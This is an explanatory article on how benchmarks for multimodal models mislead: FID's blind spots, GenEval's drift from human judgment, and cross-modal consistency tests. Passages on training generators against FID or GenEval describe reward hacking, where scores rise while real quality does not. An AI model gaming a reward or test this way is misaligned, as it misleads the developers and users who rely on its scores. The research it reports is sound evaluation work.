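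The stakes are higher in medicine, where a hospital that chose the top scorer on a benchmark could end up with a model that cannot process X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average.

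Better formatting can also look like better vision. The grading code for ScienceQA accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Llama-3.2-11B usually included the parentheses, and when Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms, its score on the same replies rose from 44.8 to 74.3 percent. Training the model to drop the parentheses would raise its score by a similar amount without improving its vision.

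The grading rule can determine whether such a change looks like progress. Suppose a team trains Pixtral to end every MMAD reply with a letter, and it now picks a letter at random on the 29 percent of questions where it used to ramble. Its new score would be about 59 percent under either rule. If the team's code abstains, the score would rise by 15 points and the team would keep the change. If the code picks the closest option, the score would fall by almost seven points and the team would discard it.

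## Image generation: when generated pictures score better than real ones

Since 2017, developers of image generators have relied mostly on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where a lower score is better. By 2026 the best generators scored lower than real photographs, but people shown both still preferred the photographs.

### From pictures to a distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to judge the generators in a paper that was mainly about a training method. The calculation begins by passing every picture through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. The network's final answer doesn't matter here. The software keeps the 2,048 numbers, or features, from the layer just before it. For the real and the generated pictures separately, it then computes the mean of each feature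 and the covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The last step treats each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with that mean and covariance, and measures how far apart the two clouds are:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance for the real pictures, μ_g and Σ_g those for the generated ones, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

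(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 0.5 and 1.2. The distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The first term grows when generated pictures differ from real ones on average, and the second when they vary too much or too little.

If another network measures the same thing but gives numbers ten times as large, the means become 0 and 5, the standard deviations 10 and 12, and the distance 29, though the pictures are the same. Multiplying the features by c multiplies the distance by c², as Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvFD*. Raw distances from different networks therefore can't be compared.

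Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging portraits of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage. The Inception Score, an older measure that does not compare generated pictures with real ones, fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved as the damage increased.

Researchers in other media soon adopted the formula with different networks. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses a network that recognizes human actions, and the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) uses features of sound. Because the networks differ, an FVD of 50 can't be compared with a FAD of 50. Each version also has the weaknesses of its network. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that blurs real videos in two ways, either with the same blur in every frame or with a new blur in each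 frame, which makes the video flicker. The flickering videos' FVD was 1.41 times that of the steadily blurred ones at the mildest level of blur, but only 1.07 times at the harshest. A team that relied on FVD could easily miss flicker that any viewer would notice.

### Training on the score

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (April 2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues compared the 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set with its training set and got an FID of 1.68. The score isn't zero because the two sets contain different photographs. Of the 22 results for earlier generators in the paper's main comparison, 12 were better (lower) than 1.68, and the lowest was 1.01.

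Years of selection may explain part of this. Researchers had long kept the designs and settings that lowered FID, but they had measured it only after training. Yang and colleagues made lowering FID the goal of training. Every term in the formula is differentiable, so in principle a team can adjust a generator's parameters to reduce FID directly. But reliably estimating the covariance of 2,048 features takes tens of thousands of pictures, and one training step handles about a thousand. When the team estimated the distance from single batches of 1,024 pictures, training made the generator worse, raising its FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

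They solved this by calculating the distance over a large stock of features from recent pictures, while adjusting the generator only through the newest batch. With a stock of 50,000, FID fell to 0.89. Replacing the stock with a running average of the mean and covariance lowered it to 0.81, and the largest generators reached 0.72 with longer training. All of these generators make a picture in one pass through the network. The method also worked on JiT-L, a generator that normally needs 200 passes per picture. With a single pass, its pictures were nonsense and its FID was 292. After training on the distance, it scored 0.77 in one pass, compared with 2.59 for the original with all 200.

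A score of 0.72 would mean little if the pictures were poor, so Yang and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of unlabeled grids, each with nine pictures from the same ImageNet category, and chose the grid with the higher visual fidelity. They preferred the newly trained generators to the originals, but they preferred real photographs to even the best generator in the study. That generator had a better FID than the photographs, 0.77, which is less than half their score, so FID ranked the two in the wrong order on fidelity. The vote was not a good test of variety, because participants judged fidelity and saw nine pictures at a time, which gave them little chance to notice whether a generator's 50,000 pictures were varied enough.

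### Six networks instead of one

Nothing in the formula requires Inception-v3, which dates from 2015. Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation with five newer networks: ConvNeXt-v2, which has a similar but more modern design; DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with text. The validation photographs' raw distance from the training set ranged from 0.04 with MAE to 56.87 with ConvNeXt-v2. To put the networks on one scale, the team divided each generator's distance by that of the validation photographs:

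ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

Real validation photographs have a ratio of 1 by definition with every network. REPA-E, one of the best earlier generators, has a ratio of 0.70 with Inception and 6.28 with CLIP. Its average over all six networks is 3.04, the lowest of any earlier generator. The paper's description of a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set is too literal, because the distance is squared and not calibrated to human perception. But a high ratio does indicate that the network can still distinguish generated pictures from photographs.

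The same team then trained copies of one small generator on the distance from different networks. These are the results:

| Trained on | FID | Ratio with CLIP | Average ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
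| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2 gave the generators a worse FID than they had before. Yet after inspecting sample pictures themselves, Yang and colleagues judged that these generators produced objects with better structure than the one trained on Inception, which had the best FID. Voters only compared generators trained on the three-network combination with the originals and with photographs, so they did not compare the Inception-trained generator with those trained on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2.

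The average ratio can't replace such a vote, because it includes the networks used for training. A generator trained on SigLIP 2 is expected to score well on SigLIP 2. The CLIP column is better evidence, since no generator in the table was trained on CLIP. The CLIP ratio falls from 21.07 for the generator trained on Inception to 10.84 for the one trained on SigLIP 2, which is closely related to CLIP. It also falls to 13.19 for the generator trained on MAE, which is not closely related to CLIP.

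Averaging over six networks reduces the blind spot but does not remove it. A large generator trained on the three-network combination has the lowest average at the standard picture size, 1.89. Its ratios with Inception, ConvNeXt-v2 and MAE are between 0.35 and 0.57, so it also scores better than real photographs on half of the networks. Its CLIP ratio, 5.77, contributes half of the total. Without CLIP, the average would have been 1.12, and the generator would have looked almost as good as real photographs. Yang and colleagues write that the average depends on the choice of networks and should not replace human evaluation.

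### What the formula leaves out

Any two sets of pictures with the same feature means and covariances have an FID of zero, even if they differ in every other way. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted them until their means and covariances approached those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs. Both scores are so high because 512 pictures are far too few for a stable estimate, and neither can be compared with scores from 50,000, but it is still absurd for noise to score better than real photographs.

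Gao and colleagues found a subtler example at a normal score, computing a single pattern of visible noise that lowered a generator's FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to every picture. They also saw the problem develop during ordinary training on the Inception distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, one generator's ratio with Inception improved by 29.4 percent while its ratio with CLIP worsened by 8.5 percent, so a team that watched only FID would have kept training. Yang and colleagues deliberately pushed a generator further, with a learning rate 100 times the usual one, and got pictures with unnatural colors and obvious flaws. The pictures' FID was 2.09, compared with 3.31 for the original generator, but the six-network average rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

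These are deliberate attacks or side effects of training on the score, and a generator that has never trained on FID is unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance. But FID also has weaknesses in ordinary use, which have been known for years. In 2022, researchers showed that the choice of resizing method alone could shift FID by several points on identical images. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that JPEG compression also affects the score, and that extra damage to a picture can even improve it. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared automatic scores with people's ability to tell generated pictures from real ones. They found that Inception features matched human judgment poorly for modern generators and undervalued diffusion models (which start from noise and remove it step by step), and they recommended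 DINOv2 features instead. In 2024 another group proposed CMMD, which uses CLIP features and a distance that doesn't assume the features follow a Gaussian distribution, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) explains.

### When better pictures raise FID

The score also depends on the photographs chosen for comparison, so changing the network or the distance doesn't solve every problem. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, used an older open generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and changed only the number of noise-removal steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally produced better pictures according to ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. Lee and Pak compared the results with six collections of images, using prompts that suited each one. FID improved with the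 two collections of faces, hardly changed with one collection, and got worse with the other three: ImageNet and two varied collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. The pattern was the same when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, and when they kept Inception but used another distance.

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how spread out a collection's features are. The features of faces cluster closely together, while those of everyday scenes are scattered. Six collections and one generator are weak evidence for a general rule, but the finding that the direction of the change depends on the collection is solid.

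In October 2026 Lee and Kim, with one author in common with the earlier paper, looked for the cause. They showed that FID can be split exactly into contributions from separate directions in feature space,

FID = FD(w₁) + FD(w₂) + … + FD(w₂₀₄₈)

where each w is a direction at right angles to all the others. In the comparison with COCO, a single direction accounted for 24 percent of the FID at 50 steps, and for two thirds of the increase between 15 and 50 steps. To find out what it represented, they used CLIP to sort COCO's photographs by 24 concepts, such as brightness, weather and the presence of food, and checked which concepts lined up with it. The best match was simplicity of composition. COCO is full of cluttered scenes, and with more steps the generator drifted further toward tidy pictures of one subject. The label is only approximate, since a direction built from simple and cluttered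 photographs alone explained about two fifths of the increase.

On this reading, FID correctly registered a growing difference between the generated pictures and COCO, which ImageReward cannot detect because it rates one picture at a time. Someone who asks for a red boat at a pier may well prefer the tidy version, but someone who needs artificial street scenes to train a self-driving car would not. FID does not measure how good each picture is. ImageReward does so imperfectly, and Lee and Kim did not check its ratings with human voters.

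### The case for FID

Researchers still have good reasons to report FID. The first is that it doesn't require human votes. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls automatic metrics an essential, reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical. Yang and colleagues needed almost 3,000 votes to settle six matchups, too many to collect for every setting of every training run. But the 50,000 pictures usually used for FID take time to generate, and Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, found that FID needs more than 10,000 to separate a generator's pictures reliably from real ones. Their alternative metric, MIND, did so with 5,000 and was about 100 times faster to compute. It compares the full distribution of the features along many random directions, so a generator can't get a good score just by matching means and covariances. However, the tests used Inception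 features, so MIND could not detect differences that those features don't capture.

FID also provides a record going back to 2017, longer than any newer metric's. Not all of the scores in it are comparable, because a fair comparison requires the same reference photographs, resizing method and number of pictures. Yang and colleagues generated new pictures from each earlier model and rescored them all with one program. Large differences in FID seem to remain reasonably consistent when the scoring network changes. Among the earlier generators, the four with the lowest FID also had the four lowest averages across six networks, though in a different order.

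The best argument for FID is that it is sensitive to missing variety. If a generator drew the same superb boat 50,000 times, every picture would get a high rating from voters and from models like ImageReward, but the features would not vary at all, so the second part of the FID formula would be very large. For most purposes this sensitivity is an advantage, though the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) lists sensitivity to "mode dropping", the loss of whole kinds of picture, as a disadvantage.

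Two other measures, precision and recall, support this. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real pictures that the generator can approximate. Lee and Pak found that FID followed recall more closely than precision on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. In Yang and colleagues' results, training the small generator on the Inception distance raised its recall from 0.52 to 0.67 and lowered its precision from 0.81 to 0.76. Real validation photographs have a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.75. Some of the fall in FID therefore reflects a real gain in variety, which the voters could not reward.

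When FID rises, a team can't tell from the score alone whether its pictures have become lower in quality or more alike. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) makes the general point that a single Fréchet distance cannot distinguish one kind of failure from another.

### Small changes in FID

FID is most likely to mislead when a small change in it decides whether a new method is accepted. Many methods are meant to produce the same pictures with less computing, for example by removing noise in fewer steps, and their developers often take an equal or lower FID as proof that quality has not suffered. Lee and Kim argue that this inference is invalid. With COCO as the reference, cutting Stable Diffusion from 50 steps to 15 improved FID but lowered ImageReward's ratings. Lee and Kim cite two published methods whose developers reasoned from FID in this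 way, but don't show that either method made pictures worse.

The opposite mistake is to reject a useful method. A team that trained its generator on SigLIP 2 would see FID rise from 3.31 to 7.71 and would probably abandon the experiment, even though the distance measured with CLIP, which was not used in training, had more than halved.

FID differences of a few hundredths are even less informative. Two earlier generators, LightningDiT and the pixel version of Drift-L, are practically tied at 1.42 and 1.43, but their six-network averages are 4.57 and 10.51. Yang and colleagues' largest pMF generator scored 0.72 after training on Inception alone and 0.77 after training on three networks. The first version has the better FID but the worse six-network average, 4.86 against 1.89. Chen adds that a gap between two scores is not a statistical test, because FID also varies with the random sample of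 pictures. A team could at least gauge this variation by generating a second set of pictures from each model.

Specialists also have to choose which network to score images with, and they have less to guide them. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) ranked 24 ways of building a generator of chest X-rays, first with Inception and then with a network trained on medical scans. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.447, and a different method came first in each.

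Some researchers now report several distances. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) gives FID, a DINOv2 distance and CMMD, and treats CMMD as the more independent check on its generator, which was built on DINOv2 features. Independent checks will matter more as more generators are trained on such distances. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) already uses Yang and colleagues' method as an optional last step, with SigLIP, Inception and MAE. FID is a training target for a generator trained this way, so a fair test needs a network that was not used in training. None of these distances measures whether a picture matches its prompt, which requires a different kind of test.

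## Image generation: how the GenEval benchmark drifted from human judgment

In a 2025 audit, people judged that 93.1 percent of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image matched their prompts. The model scored only 75.4 percent on GenEval, one of the most popular automatic tests of whether pictures match their prompts. Developers need such a test because the image-quality metric FID doesn't take the prompt into account.

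### Checking a picture with a detector

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) wrote the 553 short prompts in *GENEVAL* from templates such as "a photo of a [color] [object]". The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two different objects, two to four copies of an object, an object in a given color, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects each in a given color. All the objects come from the 80 categories labeled in COCO, because most of the best object detectors were trained on its photographs.

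For the prompt "a photo of a red boat and a green bench", GenEval first runs a detector called Mask2Former, which outlines every object it recognizes and gives each a confidence score. GenEval keeps objects that score above 0.3. For counting tasks the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many copies. If a boat and a bench are found, GenEval cuts out the boat, puts it on a gray background, and uses CLIP to find which caption fits best, from options such as "a photo of a red boat" and "a photo of a blue boat". It then does the same for the bench. For position prompts, it compares the centers of the two objects' boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. An image counts as correct only if it passes every check, and the overall score is the average of the six task scores.

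To test the grader, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 pictures. Two thirds of the pictures came from generators of the time and the rest from a search of web images. GenEval agreed with the annotators in 83 percent of cases, close to the 88 percent agreement between pairs of annotators. On the 860 pictures where the annotators were unanimous, agreement rose to 91 percent. The paper also lists cases the grader handled poorly, including objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art, which looks unlike the detector's training photographs.

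### What people saw in the same pictures

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, gave GenEval's prompts to eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Six of them also received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, since developers now often have a language model rewrite a request before drawing it. Three people judged whether each picture matched the original prompt, which made 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided. These are the results without rewriting, in percent:

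| Model | GenEval | People | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

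GenEval ranks the last three models in the order Qwen-Image, Bagel, Gemini, while people ranked them Gemini, Qwen-Image, Bagel. Gemini and Qwen-Image are practically tied in the human judgments, where Gemini leads by only 0.7 points, or about four pictures. But Bagel leads Gemini by 3.4 points on GenEval and trails it by 5.4 in the human judgments. According to Kamath and colleagues, papers usually report improvements of two to three points over the previous best model, so Bagel's lead on GenEval would have looked like a solid result even though people preferred Gemini.

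Rewriting the prompts changes scores even more. It added 5.8 to 16.7 points on GenEval, so a comparison in which only one developer rewrites prompts has little value. With rewriting, human raters gave the four newest models scores of 94.8 to 96.7 percent. By that measure, the benchmark had been saturated since Flux.1-dev came out in August 2024. GenEval's own scores ranged from 79.6 to 87.2 percent, which wrongly suggested that the models still had plenty of room to improve and that some were clearly better than others.

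Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, found the same problem using GPT-5.5 as the judge. Their system, which checks a picture against its prompt and edits or redraws it if something is missing, scored 90.0 percent on GenEval. GPT-5.5 judged 190 (83.7 percent) of the 227 pictures that GenEval had failed to be correct, including all 16 failures on prompts for two objects. If GPT-5.5 was right, and every picture that GenEval passed was correct, the system's true score was about 98 percent. This is weaker evidence than the human audit, because GPT-5.5 makes errors too and nobody checked the pictures that GenEval had passed.

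### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues blame the drift on a growing difference between the images new models generate and the COCO photographs used to train the detector. For example, Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labeled the toothbrush a bird. In COCO, toothbrushes tend to appear in bathrooms or in people's hands, and things in the sky tend to be birds. GenEval's position rules also cause errors. In a good image of a suitcase under a table, the two objects' bounding boxes overlap so much that GenEval would probably mark the image wrong.

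This explanation is plausible, but the gap would have grown even if the detector had coped with new pictures as well as it did with old ones. Suppose a grader always passes 81 percent of correct pictures and 18 percent of wrong ones. For a model that gets 42.5 percent of pictures right, like Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score is

0.425 × 81 + 0.575 × 18 = 44.8

The two kinds of error almost cancel. For a model that gets 93.1 percent right, like Gemini, it is

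0.931 × 81 + 0.069 × 18 = 76.7

The grader now sees almost no wrong pictures that it could pass by mistake, so nearly all its errors lower the score. These results are close to the real scores of 44.8 and 75.4. Such a grader would also agree with people on about 82 percent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures, much like the real grader in 2023. The net difference between two averages was always a poor measure of the grader's accuracy, because it looked small even though about one verdict in six was wrong.

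Constant error rates can't explain the rankings, though. The same hypothetical grader would give Qwen-Image 76.2 percent and Bagel 73.3, but both scored more than five points higher. The detector evidently works better on some models' pictures than on others'. A formula could correct a uniform error, but correcting one that varies by model would require new human judgments for each model. Kamath and colleagues call the growing disagreement "benchmark drift", and the term fits whichever cause matters more, since the grader stayed the same while the models changed.

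### Asking about one atom at a time

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, has 800 harder prompts. Half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO, counts go up to seven, and the relations include verbs such as "chasing". Each prompt contains three to ten "atoms", which are single objects, attributes, counts or relations. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" contains seven atoms.

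The new grader, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and asks it one question per atom, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?" It records the probability p that the model assigns to the correct answer and combines the N probabilities in two ways:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Flux.1-dev got both counts wrong when it drew the bicycles and cows. The judge assigned a probability of less than one in ten million to each correct count and 0.99 to each of the other five answers. The arithmetic mean of these seven probabilities is 0.71, roughly the share of atoms that are right, while the geometric mean is 0.01, which reflects that the picture as a whole is wrong.

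People also marked half of GenEval 2, atom by atom. No model got more than 35.8 percent of whole prompts right, so the benchmark was far from saturated. Kamath and colleagues compared graders by AUROC, the chance that a correct picture scores higher than a wrong one. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5 percent. VQAScore, an older method in which the same judge answers a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4 percent.

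AUROC measures only whether a grader ranks pictures correctly, and Soft-TIFA's scores are still too high. On whole prompts without rewriting, it gave Gemini 44.6 percent, while people gave 31.0. The 13.6-point gap is not much smaller than the one that discredited GenEval. The geometric mean must be part of the reason. If the judge gives six atoms a probability close to 1 and the seventh 0.01, the picture still scores about 0.52, while people would count it as wrong. Soft-TIFA ranks the top three models correctly, but it puts Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image at 10.8 points, compared with 4.2 in the human ratings.

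The judge model, Qwen3-VL, is also bad at recognizing actions such as one animal chasing another. In images from the four newest generators, people accepted 65.0 percent of the verbs, while Soft-TIFA gave them a score of 31.4. A developer who relied on the automatic score would conclude that the generators are much worse at drawing verbs than they are. Unnoticed flaws in vision-language models can now distort the scores of image generators.

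Judge models also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues repeated the grading with three generations of Qwen's vision-language models. With VQAScore, each model graded images well when the generator was older than itself, and progressively worse when the generator was newer. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, perhaps because a simple question about one object is easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of picture, but the researchers expect it could drift too.

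Small score differences on GenEval 2 need as much caution as they did on the original GenEval. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, the geometric-mean score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging over four images per prompt reduces these to about 0.6 and 1.2.

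Even large gains on GenEval 2 may not carry over to other prompts. Mun and colleagues' system raised FLUX.2-klein's score on the benchmark from 34.2 to 71.5 percent, mostly by getting counts right. They then had volunteers compare the system's pictures with the plain model's for 200 prompts from DrawBench, an older and more varied collection. The volunteers judged that the system's picture matched the prompt better in 54.1 percent of comparisons, with ties counted as half, and the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the GenEval 2 result, because few ordinary requests specify both the number and color of objects.

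### Newer judges and human votes

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to judge generated pictures by imitating the verdicts of a much larger model, without any human ratings. Compared with earlier graders on seven collections of pictures that people had rated, the new judge came first on five, and GenEval 2's method came first on the other two. On one of those two, GenEval's own collection, the original detector's scores had a rank correlation of 0.475 with the human ratings, compared with 0.604 for GenEval 2's method and 0.589 for the new judge. All three correlations are moderate at best. A judge trained this way can also inherit the larger model's mistakes, and the larger model here was another Qwen3-VL model.

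How developers use a judge may matter as much as which judge they choose. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score one picture at a time with judges that choose the better of two. When Qwen3-VL-8B compared pairs instead of scoring single pictures, its agreement with human choices rose from 58.3 to 83.7 percent on a test of edited photographs, but only from 49.1 to 60.5 percent on pictures generated from scratch. The team showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. For seven image-editing models, the ranking from these comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking on LMArena, the public voting site that began as Chatbot Arena. Single-picture scores from GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.36. Because the correlations cover only seven models and come from different judges, they give only a rough idea of the advantage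 of comparing pairs.

Arenas rank image generators by asking people to choose between pictures. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an arena that the developers of Boogu-Image, an open image generator, built after failing to get access to the public arena's platform. They collected more than 4,000 blind votes on pairs of pictures from nine models and converted the votes into Elo scores. Their ranking matched LMArena's perfectly for the models they compared, which is reassuring because developers who run their own arena have an interest in the result.

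The votes often disagree with GenEval. HiDream-O1-Image has the highest GenEval score in the Boogu team's table, 0.90, yet voters ranked it below Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo, which scored 0.84. The team also argues that GPT-Image-2, the voters' favorite, ranks only in the middle of six models on GenEval, but this is weaker evidence because the team's longer table puts it second of 14, at 0.89.

GenEval checks only whether the requested objects are there, while voters also reward beauty and realism, so a disagreement with voters doesn't prove that GenEval's grade is wrong. Kamath and colleagues asked separately about the match with the prompt and the picture's quality, which makes their audit better evidence of grading errors than any arena.

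### Tuning a generator to please the detector

GenEval's errors matter more now that developers use the test for training as well as measurement. In reinforcement learning, a generator draws many pictures, a program scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) calls GenEval a "verifiable" reward and reports training a model on it, then evaluating the result with the same grader. This risks reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as exploiting weaknesses in an imperfect reward, so that the score rises while performance on the true goal suffers.

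In the audit, GenEval failed 24.6 percent of Gemini's pictures, while people rejected only 6.9 percent, so at least 72 percent of the failures were correct by human judgment. A team that trained such a model to reduce its GenEval failures could waste most of its effort changing pictures that people already accepted, perhaps by making toothbrushes look more like the ones in COCO.

Training on GenEval can bring real improvements in weaker models. The best evidence comes from *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), which studies Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, using GenEval's detector as the reward. That training had raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts in GenEval's style and had three people label the resulting images.

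For the 79 prompts that specified a position, one picture from the trained model was correct 92 percent of the time, while a person who looked through eight pictures from the original model found a correct one only 52 percent of the time. On the other prompts, looking through three of the original model's pictures was as good as taking one from the trained model, so training had mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already draw.

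A company could therefore skip the training, draw 16 pictures with the original model and let a vision-language model pick the best. Whether that is good enough depends on who grades the result. These are the shares of correct pictures, in percent:

| Judged by | Original model, best of 16 | Trained model, one picture | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | −5.5 |
| Detector | 59.5 | 70.4 | −10.8 |
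| Vision-language model | 77.1 | 76.6 | +0.5 |

The detector differed from the one used in training, but it worked the same way and used the same CLIP color check. It passed 89.7 percent of the trained model's correct pictures and 78.9 percent of the original model's, which made the benefit of training look twice as large as people found it. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7 percent of the wrong pictures that another vision-language model had picked from the original model's 16, compared with 18.8 percent of the trained model's wrong pictures, so its scores showed no benefit from training.

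The choice of grader could determine whether a company trains its model or generates 16 images per prompt and picks one. Training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, and Bhatnagar calculates that it uses less compute overall than generating 16 images each time after about 267,000 prompts. A company that trusted the detector would train too readily, while one that trusted the vision-language judge might never train, even if its customers often asked for one object to the left of another. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge that differs from both the training reward and the model that picks the images, or checking the images by hand.

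The Boogu team released a model that scored 0.85 on GenEval, though another configuration scored 0.92. The team considers the released model stronger, but it would have chosen the other one if it had decided by GenEval score.

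## The same question in text, speech and pictures

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a written exam and 60 percent on questions about recordings. The model may be bad at processing sound, but the audio questions may also have been harder or the grader stricter. Because the two tests share no questions, we can't tell which from the scores. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by asking the same question as text, speech or a picture. A model that gives the same answer in every form has cross-modal consistency.

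A model can score the same on written and spoken versions of a test without getting the same questions right. If it answers 80 percent correctly in each form, the share it gets right in both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. In general, for accuracies a and b, this share lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. Narrowing the range requires comparing results question by question, which separate benchmarks don't allow.

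### Words typed and words in a picture

The easiest way to change a question's form without changing its content is to present its text as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, December 2025) tested 15 models this way. Each model got every question as text, as an image, and as a mixture of the two. It also had to transcribe the image, and the main results exclude every question on which it misread a letter or digit.

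Their main measure is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in all three forms. It ranged from 6.6 percent for DeepSeek's smallest model to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. Some of the questions came from old benchmarks such as MMLU, but the researchers also generated new systems of equations that no model could have memorized. These are some of the results on the equations, in percent:

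| Model | Correct, text | Correct, mixed | Correct, image | Same answer in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 91.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 73.3 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 50.7 |
| Mistral-Small | 60.7 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.2 | 58.9 | 57.4 | 41.9 |

Mistral-Small's three accuracies are within 1.3 points of each other, so someone comparing only the averages would have concluded that the form made no difference. If the model had solved the same equations each time, its answers would have matched on at least 60 percent of them, but they matched on 41.3 percent. Part of this inconsistency may be general instability, since a model near the limit of its ability may also change its answer when someone rewords a typed question.

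Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with text, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models are inconsistent between text and images. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 percent on MMLU with text and 77.0 percent with images, but MMLU has circulated as text for years. On the new equations, six of the 15 models did better with images. The smallest InternVL3 model scored 33.3 percent with images and 14.0 percent with text.

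A model's score on questions shown as images also depends on how the images are rendered. A harder version of the test showed each question in ten legible images with different fonts, resolutions and colors. Color and resolution affected accuracy even when the models had read the text correctly, but font did not. Few people would think to record these rendering choices as part of an evaluation protocol.

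### One item in six arrangements

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to sound. The benchmark has 10,220 multiple-choice items, each built from matching text, sound and pictures or video. For a barking dog, these might be the words "dog barking", a recording and a photograph. The question uses one medium and the four answer options use another, which makes six arrangements of each item and 61,320 questions in all. When the researchers left out the question, accuracy was 25.1 percent, about the level of guessing, so the options alone did not reveal the answer.

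Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now several versions old, was the best of the models that handle all three media. The table shows its results and those of people, in percent correct:

| Question → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sound → text (A→T) | 71.0 | 92.4 |
| Sound → pictures (A→V) | 58.9 | 91.5 |
| Text → sound (T→A) | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| Text → pictures (T→V) | 79.8 | 91.8 |
| Pictures → sound (V→A) | 60.8 | 86.4 |
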